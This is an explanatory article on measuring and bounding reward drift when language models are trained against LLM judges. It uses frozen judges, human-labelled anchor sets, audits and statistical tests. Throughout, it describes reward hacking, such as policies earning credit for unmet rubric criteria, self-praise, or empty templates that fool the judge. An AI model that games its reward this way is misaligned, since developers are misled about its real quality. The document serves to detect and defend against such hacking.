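# Detecting and bounding reward drift with frozen judges, human-labelled sets and human audits

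## The training loop and how its reward drifts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. This second stage, called post-training, relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a scorer gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. A short script can compute the reward when the task is a sum or a program with unit tests. No such script exists for an essay or a long piece of research, and paying people to score every output in a training run costs too much. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, which is either another language model or the model being trained, given a different prompt.

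The judge stands in for human opinion. Reward drift occurs when the gap between its scores and human judgment of the same outputs grows during training. This can happen in two ways: the model being trained can start producing outputs that the judge overrates, and the judge itself can change if developers keep training it.

The reward curve alone does not reveal drift. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every model eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from the judge that trained it. A separate, larger language model then scored the same outputs. By its scores, models trained against judges that reason before scoring had improved, while models trained against non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, meaning that they earned the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Because the second scorer was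 also a language model, the result does not establish that people would judge the outputs the same way.

### One turn of the loop

In each turn of the training loop, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a batch of tasks and attempts each one, usually several times. If the policy is an agent that uses tools, each attempt leaves a trajectory, the full record of its steps, tool calls and results. The live judge, the language model that supplies the reward at that moment, scores each output or trajectory, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the policy. In some systems the developers also update the judge before the next turn. Engineers save the state of the policy and the judge at intervals, and they can take measurements at each saved state, called a checkpoint.

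The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), leaves out the judge update. Developers collect human comparisons between outputs, train a reward model to predict them, and freeze that model before they train the policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that the frozen reward model had become a bottleneck, because it cannot improve along with the policy. They took Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. From there a turn went like this:

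1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the current model sampled four answers to each.
2. The same model, now under a grading prompt, scored each answer from 0 to 5. It did this three times per answer, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a pair, unless their scores tied.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one, trained the next model on these pairs.

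The next model then answered and graded the following batch. Because the same weights produced both the answers and the grades, every update to the policy also updated the judge.

Later models beat the starting baseline by growing margins in blind human comparisons, though these covered only 50 instructions and the researchers did the annotation themselves. The judge's agreement with held-out human rankings also rose. The third model's answers were more than twice as long as the first's. Judges are known to favour long answers, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their framework.

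More recent systems use a judge that changes during large-scale training. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's model ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. During training, the developers keep updating this critic on outputs from tasks with verifiable answers so that its standards change "in lockstep with the policy's evolution", which they intend as an improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an even closer link between policy and judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network also judges trajectories using rubrics, and reinforcement learning optimises acting and judging together. The developers rightly count it as an advantage that this needs only a small set of human annotations, but a team that collects few human labels also has few with which to detect drift.

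A judge's scoring can change even when its weights don't. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a fixed snapshot of the starting model as judge throughout training, but adds rubric criteria one at a time and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight, so an output that earned a high reward early in the run may earn a lower one later. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the policy. At each step the policy writes answers, the generator writes rubric sets, and a judge model scores every answer against every set, after which the policy and the generator are both updated. For measurement, "the judge" therefore has to mean the weights, the prompt (including the rubric) and the sampling settings together. A frozen judge keeps all three fixed and scores outputs only for measurement.

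Researchers disagree about whether the live judge should change during training. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on chemistry models, keeps it frozen on the grounds that a shifting reward obscures which outputs deserved credit and can destabilise training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that if the judge does not improve, the policy soon stops improving or starts to overfit the reward, so it has the model compare its own judgments and learn from the comparison. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat prompts, the resulting model had a win rate of 39.4%, against 35.5% for a version without judge training. GPT-4 picked the winners, so the figures are modest evidence about human preference. For agents, *ARCO* (2026) updates the policy and a rubric-writing evaluator on the same trajectories, so that the evaluator keeps up with new kinds of failure.

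The argument for changing the judge during training seems sound. As a policy gets better at its task, it produces new kinds of output, which a fixed judge may grade badly. But if the judge changes, that change becomes another possible explanation for a rise in the reward.

### KL divergence: how far the policy has moved

The policy update usually includes a brake. Without one, the algorithm can push the policy into text that scores well and makes little sense. The common brake, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as part of most RLHF implementations, is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Write P(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, and Q(y) for the probability under the reference model. Then

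KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The value is zero when the two models have identical output distributions, and it grows as the policy shifts probability towards outputs that the reference model rarely produced.

Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that has moved to 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference model (using natural logarithms). If the reference model had given the first answer a probability of only 0.01, the same policy's KL divergence would be about 3.8. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

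Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so engineers sample outputs from the policy, compute each output's log-probability under the policy and the reference model, and average the difference. The training reward is the judge's score minus a constant times this estimate. A larger constant keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The engineers' choice of reference model matters. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified self-rewarding loop in which the reward for an answer at round t is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it. The next model maximises this reward minus a KL penalty towards the current model, so both the reward and the reference change every round. Many small steps can add up to a large change in the policy, which only a comparison with the original model will show. The loop also uses no human scores.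 Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, but their proof has no term for agreement with people.

Engineers watch KL during training because a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model, as Lambert notes. But KL is a poor measure of reward drift, because a policy that has learned the task and one that has only learned to score well with the judge may have the same KL from their starting points.

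### The gap and its two parts

Measuring drift takes three averages over one set of outputs, all on the same scale. Take a sample of what the policy produces at step t. Let Jₜ be the live judge's mean score on that sample, J₀ the mean score that the starting judge gives to the same sample, and H the mean score from people. The gap at step t is Jₜ − H. Adding and subtracting J₀ splits it exactly:

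gap = (Jₜ − J₀) + (J₀ − H)

The first bracket is judge movement, the difference between the scores the live judge and the starting judge would give these outputs. The second is exploitation, where the policy produces outputs that even an unchanged judge rates above their worth. Freezing the live judge sets the first bracket to zero but does not reduce the second. For example, Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a frozen copy of the starting judge accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after training than before.

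In an invented example, the live judge gives the policy's outputs at one checkpoint a mean score of 0.85, the starting judge gives them 0.74, and people give them 0.66. The gap between the live judge's score and the human score is 0.19, of which judge movement accounts for 0.11 and exploitation for 0.08. An engineer who had only the live judge's score and the human score could calculate the total inflation, but would not know that retraining the judge had added more of it than the policy had.

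Few judges agree with people perfectly, so the second bracket is seldom zero before training starts. Suppose, as another invented figure, that the starting judge overrated the untrained policy's outputs by 0.03. The gap has then grown by 0.16 rather than 0.19, and 0.05 of the 0.08 is new. Teams that don't measure the gap at step zero will attribute this initial error to training.

Judge movement can be an improvement. If the starting judge still gives 0.74 and people 0.66, but the retrained live judge gives 0.68, movement is now −0.06 and the gap has shrunk to 0.02, because the live judge has learned to discount most of what the policy was exploiting. Upward movement can also be right, if the starting judge underrated a kind of good work that was new to it. Only evidence from outside the judges, meaning human labels or checkable results, can show whether a change was a correction or a corruption,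 because the two judges' scores look the same in either case.

The means also don't reliably show how drift affects training, because most training algorithms respond to differences between outputs rather than to the level of the scores. Yuan and colleagues trained on the best and worst of four answers, and Kimi K2's algorithm subtracts the average reward for a prompt's answers from each answer's reward. If a judge update adds 0.1 to every score, the reward curve jumps but the policy learns exactly what it would have learned without the update. An update that adds 0.2 to confident answers and subtracts 0.2 from cautious ones can leave the mean unchanged while teaching the policy to bluff. The gap is therefore worth computing separately for different kinds of task and output.

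Judges that only compare outputs need another adjustment. *Rubric Curriculum RL* sets an output's reward under one criterion to its win rate against the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. If every comparison has exactly one winner, those win rates average one half at every step, however much the policy changes. To get an average that can rise or fall, a team has to compare new outputs against a stored set of old ones.

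### Four measurements

The terms of the split come from more than one measurement. A frozen copy of the starting judge gives that judge's score. H comes from a human audit, in which people label a sample of the policy's fresh outputs or trajectories. Two other sources help to interpret the result. An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled examples that stays out of training and that the live judge rescores at each checkpoint. Checkable tasks have results that an answer key, a unit test or the state of the environment can verify without a judge. These tasks also give the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong or bad outputs that it accepts.

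| Measurement | What it detects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge on new outputs | Judge movement, when set beside the live judge's score on the same outputs | Whether a rise in the frozen judge's own score is progress or exploitation |
| Live judge on the anchor set | Judge movement on known examples, and whether it goes towards the human labels or away from them | Exploitation, and any judge movement confined to outputs unlike the anchor examples |
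| Humans on new outputs | The gap itself and, with a frozen judge's score, its two parts | Faults that people also miss, and rare failures outside the sample |
| Answer keys on new outputs | Wrong results that the judge accepts | Tasks without a checkable result, and qualities other than correctness |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because both concern a change in the judge. The split defines judge movement on the policy's current outputs, while the anchor set consists of older outputs. A live judge can reproduce its original scores on every anchor example and still have become more lenient towards a style of answer that the policy recently adopted. It can also change its scores on anchor examples that no longer resemble anything the policy writes, which has little effect on training.

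A frozen judge and an anchor set need only computing time once the labels exist, so a team can run both at every checkpoint. Human audits are slow, so most teams will have them for only a few checkpoints. Between audits, the engineer knows the live score Jₜ and the frozen score J₀ but has to guess at H. If Jₜ rises while J₀ stays flat, the live judge has changed. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be producing something that both versions of the judge overrate. The engineer needs the next audit or a batch of checkable tasks to tell which.

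All of this assumes that the starting judge stays the point of comparison. A team will eventually want a refresh, meaning a planned replacement or retraining of the live judge, the frozen judge or the anchor set. Replacing the frozen judge changes the meaning of J₀ and the size of both parts of the gap. Figures from before and after the change can be compared only if the old and new frozen judges both score at least one common batch of outputs.

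## Scoring new outputs with a judge that never changes

A frozen copy of the starting judge isolates judge movement, but it has the same weaknesses as the judge that the policy is learning to satisfy. If confident wrong answers score well with one, they score well with the other. A team can learn more from a second frozen judge, a stronger model that plays no part in training and scores the policy's new outputs at every checkpoint. Write G for its mean score at step t. The exploitation term then splits again:

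J₀ − H = (J₀ − G) + (G − H)

The team can compute the first bracket without human labels, as often as it can run the stronger judge. The second bracket is the stronger judge's error, which the team can't measure until people score the same outputs. In the earlier invented example, the starting judge gave 0.74 and people gave 0.66. A stronger judge that gave 0.69 would detect 0.05 of the 0.08 difference and miss the other 0.03.

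### Choosing and pinning the judge

The frozen judge should come from a different model family than the training judge, which lowers the chance that both make the same mistakes. It should also be the better grader, and the team has to check this against human labels before training starts, because a newer or more expensive model may not grade any better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared judges' grades with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, about 3,200 per field. It used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. Three leading commercial models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model often used as a training judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, scored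 about 80 in both fields, level with the commercial models.

The answers in that comparison came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the figures measure how well the judges grade ordinary answers. The judges may do worse on answers that reinforcement learning has pushed towards a judge's weak points, which are the answers a frozen judge has to grade.

Besides the judge's weights and prompt, the team has to freeze the temperature (how random each word choice is), the number of scores it averages per output, and the code that extracts a score from the judge's reply.

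A judge behind a commercial API is hard to freeze because the provider holds the weights. The provider can point the same model name at a new version, withdraw an old version halfway through a run, or change the software that serves it, and the customer may notice only a small shift in the scores. Requesting a dated version helps. Mahmoud and colleagues graded one benchmark with the GPT-4.1 release of 14 April 2025, whereas *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names its judges without a date. The provider can still withdraw a dated version, so an open-weight model that the team stores itself is safer. The GPT-OSS-120B result suggests that such a model need not be much less accurate.

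A team that has to use a judge through an API can keep a few hundred old outputs with their original scores and have the judge grade them again at each checkpoint. The text has not changed, so if the scores move by more than they vary between repeated gradings, the judge has changed.

The frozen judge's score should not be part of the reward, and it should carry little weight when the team chooses which checkpoint to keep. Picking the best of many checkpoints by one judge's score is a mild form of optimisation against that judge.

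Before training, the team sets aside a fixed set of prompts, has the untrained policy answer them, and scores the answers with both judges. At regular intervals, the current policy answers the same prompts under the same sampling settings, both judges score the new answers, and the team stores everything. The prompts stay the same because an easier batch could look like progress. Two judges may use a scale differently, so a 0.7 from a strict judge can mean better work than a 0.8 from a lenient one. Each judge's change since the start of training is therefore more informative than the raw difference between their scores.

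If the live judge is also being retrained, the team still needs the frozen copy of the starting judge to separate drift caused by changes in the outputs from drift caused by changes in the judge.

### Two experiments with reward models

The method is older than LLM judges. Researchers tried it in two 2022 experiments on reward models that stayed fixed during training, so all of the drift came from the policy.

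In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model (their name for a reward model) on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one preference model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the model that supplied the reward gave the higher mean. Larger preference models were harder to exploit than smaller ones. Because a preference model's scores are meaningful only relative to one another, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's mean score on a held-out set of several thousand samples before comparing them. The same correction works for LLM judges.

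Splitting the data catches errors that one preference model learned by chance from its half, but it misses errors that both models learned, such as favouring long answers because the labellers did. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed the uncertainty about the second judge by making it the truth by definition. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people, and smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence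 from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is zero at the start. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how soon the gains erode. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, which for best-of-n lies at d = α/(2β), and the gold score is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gains are gone at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. (The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

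Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. The KL penalty did not raise the policy's gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted much like stopping the run early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what would happen if a proxy's score were just the gold score plus independent noise. With normally distributed scores, each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of gold score:

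Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

In that case the gap between the two judges widens for as long as training continues, but the gold score never falls, so a widening gap is weak evidence of harm. The gold score did fall in these experiments, which is much stronger evidence because simple noise of this kind cannot make it fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. A team can't look up α and β for its own judge and prompts, so it can't calculate in advance when its run will peak. It can still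 expect performance to rise and then fall, and space its checkpoints closely enough to see the peak.

### The exploitation rate

Average scores can hide exploitation when a policy earns deserved and undeserved credit at the same time, so Mahmoud and colleagues counted individual rubric criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions, each with a weighted rubric. A training judge marked every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was in effect the weighted share marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the other, and neither changed during training.

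A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served only for measurement. Every 25 training iterations the policy answered the same 300 test prompts per field, and the training judge and the panel graded the answers with the same rubrics and the same grading prompt. For each criterion, with rubric weight w, let N be 1 if the training judge credits it at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let X be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Then

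exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × X) / Σ(w × N)

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one panel model had accepted that criterion, the rate would have been zero, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
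|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was credit that no panel member would have given. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same increase, about 25 percentage points, so the effect is not limited to small models. However, each configuration was trained only once.

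The increase in the rate is better evidence than its level, because the rate was already 39% and 63% at the first measurement, when the policy had had little time to learn any exploits. Some of the rate is probably ordinary grading error. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, so criteria flip between met and unmet by chance, and a lenient judge's mistakes turn up among the new credits. The rate also leaves out credit that the policy keeps from earlier checkpoints, so it doesn't measure the total false credit.

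Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models sort them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have got better at triggering the kinds of error the judge already made, without finding new ones.

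Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar reversal. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain from training. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. A fall of about 0.015 in a single run is small, but an engineer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop. The exploitation rate also doesn't test whether the rubric is sound, and without the rubric the panel usually preferred the untrained model's answers even to those of the policy trained under the stronger judge.

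Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses no judge at all. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric visible in its instructions. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the same policy assigns to these answers with the rubric in view and without it:

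Δ = average of [ ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and the rubric) ]

Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, from the prompt alone, the answers it would write if it could see the rubric. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Δ peaked partway through the run, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with that judge, stopping at either peak lost little panel reward. Across the three policy sizes, the loss was at most 0.13% at the peak of Δ and between 0.45% and 1.81% at the peak of the training reward.

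The signal works only if the policy writes good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this for both runs under GPT-4o-mini, and in the medical run the panel's reward for such answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. A team that relies on Δ would have to repeat the check on its own policy, so it would still need a trusted judge, though less often.

### When the frozen judge's bias grows

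Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, which supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a single frozen judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on benchmarks outside the training data. The frozen judge's price per token was about 20 times higher. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical prompts, the frozen judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On 368 science prompts from the benchmark ResearchQA, the frozen judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

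Could a biased frozen judge produce such a divergence by itself? Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias could not. A judge that is always five points too harsh lowers its whole curve by five points, and a constant shift can't make a rising curve turn down. In symbols, let the frozen judge's mean score be G = Q + b, where Q is the true quality of the outputs and b is the judge's average bias on them. Between two checkpoints,

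change in G = change in Q + change in b

The argument holds if b is constant, because the last term is then zero. But b can change during training because it is an average over the policy's outputs, which themselves change. If a judge penalizes length more than people do and the policy's answers grow longer, G falls even if people would see no decline. This may have happened in the science run, where every late answer reached the length limit, although reaching the limit may also have made the answers worse.

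A bias can also move the other way, which is more dangerous. If the frozen judge scores the policy's new output patterns as highly as the training judge does, b rises and can hide a fall in Q, so both curves go up and the team gets no warning.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims hold under a constant bias "but not a distribution-dependent one". They support their interpretation with the pattern of criteria that only the training judge credited, and with the policy's late answers, which had turned into templates of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The templates are stronger evidence, because a person can recognise an empty template without trusting either judge. Together with the size of the science decline, they make real exploitation the most likely explanation.

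Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. The same reduced rubric applies to all attempts at a prompt, which keeps their rewards comparable. With half the criteria dropped, the frozen judge's mean score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on the science benchmark, compared with 50.4%. Peak scores hardly differed, and scores still declined after the peak, but by less. Dropout also changes the style of the answers, so this comparison depends on the frozen judge's bias being similar for both styles.

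Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the bias depend on the output from the beginning. In their model a judge's score for an output y is

score = true quality + B(y) + noise

and reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises over training while average true quality stalls or falls. To watch this happen, they took an ordinary judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medicine. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting at various points between step 68 and step 478.

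The judges did not change during these runs. The bonus had little effect while the policy rarely produced the feature, and a large effect once it did so routinely. If a judge with this bias were the frozen judge for another run, and that run's policy drifted into self-praise, the self-praise would raise the judge's scores without improving the outputs. Rewarding self-praise can also make a policy much worse. The policy trained on medical prompts with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the policy trained without the bonus.

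Wang and colleagues also found that the policy sooner exploited features that tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, probably because training rewarded the two together. Self-praise accompanied worse answers at first, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. A few hundred steps without divergence are therefore only mildly reassuring.

If a team suspects that a feature is raising the frozen judge's scores, it can remove the feature from a sample of outputs without changing the content, then have the judge score both versions. If removing the feature lowers the score by 0.04 on average, and the share of outputs with the feature has risen from 10% to 60%, the feature accounts for about 0.02 of the change in G. People still have to decide whether the feature deserves the higher score.

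### Finding the feature in the logs

Noticing the feature is harder. Wang and colleagues built a language model agent that searches the training logs for it. The agent has access to each output's training step, prompt, rubric and training reward, but not its score without the bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the training step at which it became common.

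The best version detected all six cases of hacking. Its errors in dating the onset totalled 120 steps, 82 of them from the one run where the hacking emerged gradually. General-purpose coding agents also found all six, with total errors between 198 and 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three examples at each of 16 steps and considered each step separately, missed three of the six, and showing it the reward did not help. The search cost the researchers about five cents per run. Each run contained exactly one planted shortcut, so the results give no false-alarm rate and little idea of how the agent would handle several subtle hacks at once.

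In an earlier trial, an agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of one run. It recognised the shortcut but placed its onset at step 631, while the reference onset was step 116. A team that stores the outputs from every checkpoint can go back and find where the shortcut began, then pick the last checkpoint before it.

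## Re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled examples

When a retrained live judge and its frozen copy diverge, a fixed set of human-labelled examples, or anchor set, can show which agrees more closely with people, at least on the kinds of output the set contains. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains why the policy can't distort this comparison. The outputs and labels stay the same, so any shift in scores beyond sampling noise must come from the judge.

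### Choosing the items

A random sample of the policy's outputs from before training is the obvious source of examples, but it will contain few bad outputs if the policy is already good. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, so only those few examples help estimate it. If 5% of outputs are bad, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 bad ones. If the judge accepts 20% of bad outputs, the estimated rate will then have a standard error of 8 percentage points. With 250 bad outputs, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

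*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set built with this in mind. The paper's judges at Netflix pass or fail short messages that tell viewers why they might like a title. People had failed about 54% of the set's roughly 900 labelled messages, a far higher share than among the messages the system normally generates. Writing experts supplied examples of known failures, a language model generated borderline cases for people to rate, and the rest came from the system.

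A judge's accuracy depends on the share of outputs that are bad, so its accuracy on a fixed labelled set can differ from its accuracy on ordinary outputs. A judge that accepts 95% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones is right 87.5% of the time on a balanced set, and about 94% of the time when only 5% of outputs are bad. This matters little for detecting drift, because the team is looking for a change in accuracy.

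Borderline cases are useful because a small change in the judge is most likely to flip its verdict there. But a set of only hard cases can miss a decline, since a judge can get better at them while getting worse at easy ones. The team should include plenty of ordinary outputs and record the difficulty and task type of every item, so it can compute results for each group separately. If the set has five equal groups and the judge becomes 20 points less accurate on one of them, overall accuracy falls by only 4 points. Li found the same dilution when monitoring new outputs. A mild decline confined to one topic and one criterion never triggered an alarm in the pooled scores, but separate monitors for each topic could detect it.

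### The labels and their ceiling

Each item needs more than one label because annotators make mistakes and disagree about borderline cases. Suppose each annotator gets 10% of pass-or-fail labels wrong, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect judge would match a single annotator's labels 90% of the time and the majority label of three annotators about 97% of the time. Disagreement between annotators therefore limits the judge's measured accuracy, although the limit is higher than the rate at which annotators agree. A judge that scores 99% against either set of labels is probably reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes. Real annotators also share some errors, which a majority vote can't remove.

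Kong and colleagues use rater disagreement to set a pass mark for the judge. At least three people rate each item in a weekly sample, and the researchers compare each rater, and the judge, with the majority label. The judge passes if its agreement rate is no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters match the majority on 94%, 90% and 86% of items, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the pass mark is 82%. This allows for weeks with difficult items, but careless raters also lower the pass mark by disagreeing more often. With only three raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

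*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a less labour-intensive scheme. The judge and one reviewer label each conversation independently, and if they disagree, a second reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. However, nobody rechecks errors that the judge and the first reviewer share, and the judge's reasoning may sway the second reviewer. Both problems make the judge look more accurate than it is, so annotators of an anchor set should work without seeing any judge's output.

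### What to record at each checkpoint

The team should store every individual verdict, because later comparisons need them, and compute these figures for the whole set and for each stratum:

- **Accuracy:** the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. For numerical scores, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses the share of exact matches and the mean absolute error, and recomputes both after each revision of the judge's prompt.
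- **Mean offset:** the average of the judge's score minus the human score. It is positive when the judge is more lenient than people.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of outputs people failed that the judge passes.

The mean offset can hide changes that cancel out. Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash and compared their scores on about 1,500 assistant answers. The mean correctness score moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two judges gave the same correctness score to just 70% of the answers.

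Kong and colleagues also have their annotators write down why an item fails, and they count how often the judge rejects it for the same reason. A judge that rejects a bad output for the wrong reason may accept other bad outputs.

### Comparing two checkpoints item by item

Suppose an anchor set has 500 items, half good and half bad. The starting judge gets 410 right (82%), and the judge at a later checkpoint gets 390 right (78%). If the team treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

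√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) ≈ 0.025

and z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time, so the team might reasonably ignore it.

But both judges scored the same items, and that calculation throws the pairing away. Suppose 50 verdicts turned from right to wrong, 30 turned from wrong to right, and the other 420 stayed as they were. If the judge had become neither better nor worse overall, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test therefore needs only the items that changed:

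z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) ≈ 2.2

Chance would produce a result this extreme only about 2.5% of the time. The paired version, McNemar's test, is more sensitive because item difficulty cancels out. Random variation in the judge's verdicts adds changes in both directions, which makes a real shift harder to detect but doesn't bias the test. Scoring each item several times and averaging reduces this noise.

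Accuracy can also understate the change. Say 40 of the 50 new errors are bad outputs that the judge now accepts, and 25 of the 30 corrections are good outputs that it now accepts:

| | Starting judge | Later judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 500 items | 82% | 78% |
| Good outputs accepted | 205 of 250 (82%) | 220 of 250 (88%) |
| Bad outputs accepted | 45 of 250 (18%) | 80 of 250 (32%) |
| Mean offset (accept = 1, reject = 0) | 0.00 | +0.10 |

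The judge has become more lenient towards everything, and the false-positive rate has nearly doubled behind a 4-point fall in accuracy.

Even the paired test needs a fairly large set. At the usual 5% threshold, it would detect a true change of this size only about 60% of the time with 500 items, and about 80% of the time with 800. In a stratum of 100 items with the same proportion of changed verdicts, accuracy would have to move by about 8 points to reach z = 2. Testing every stratum at every checkpoint will also produce false alarms unless the team adjusts the threshold for the number of tests.

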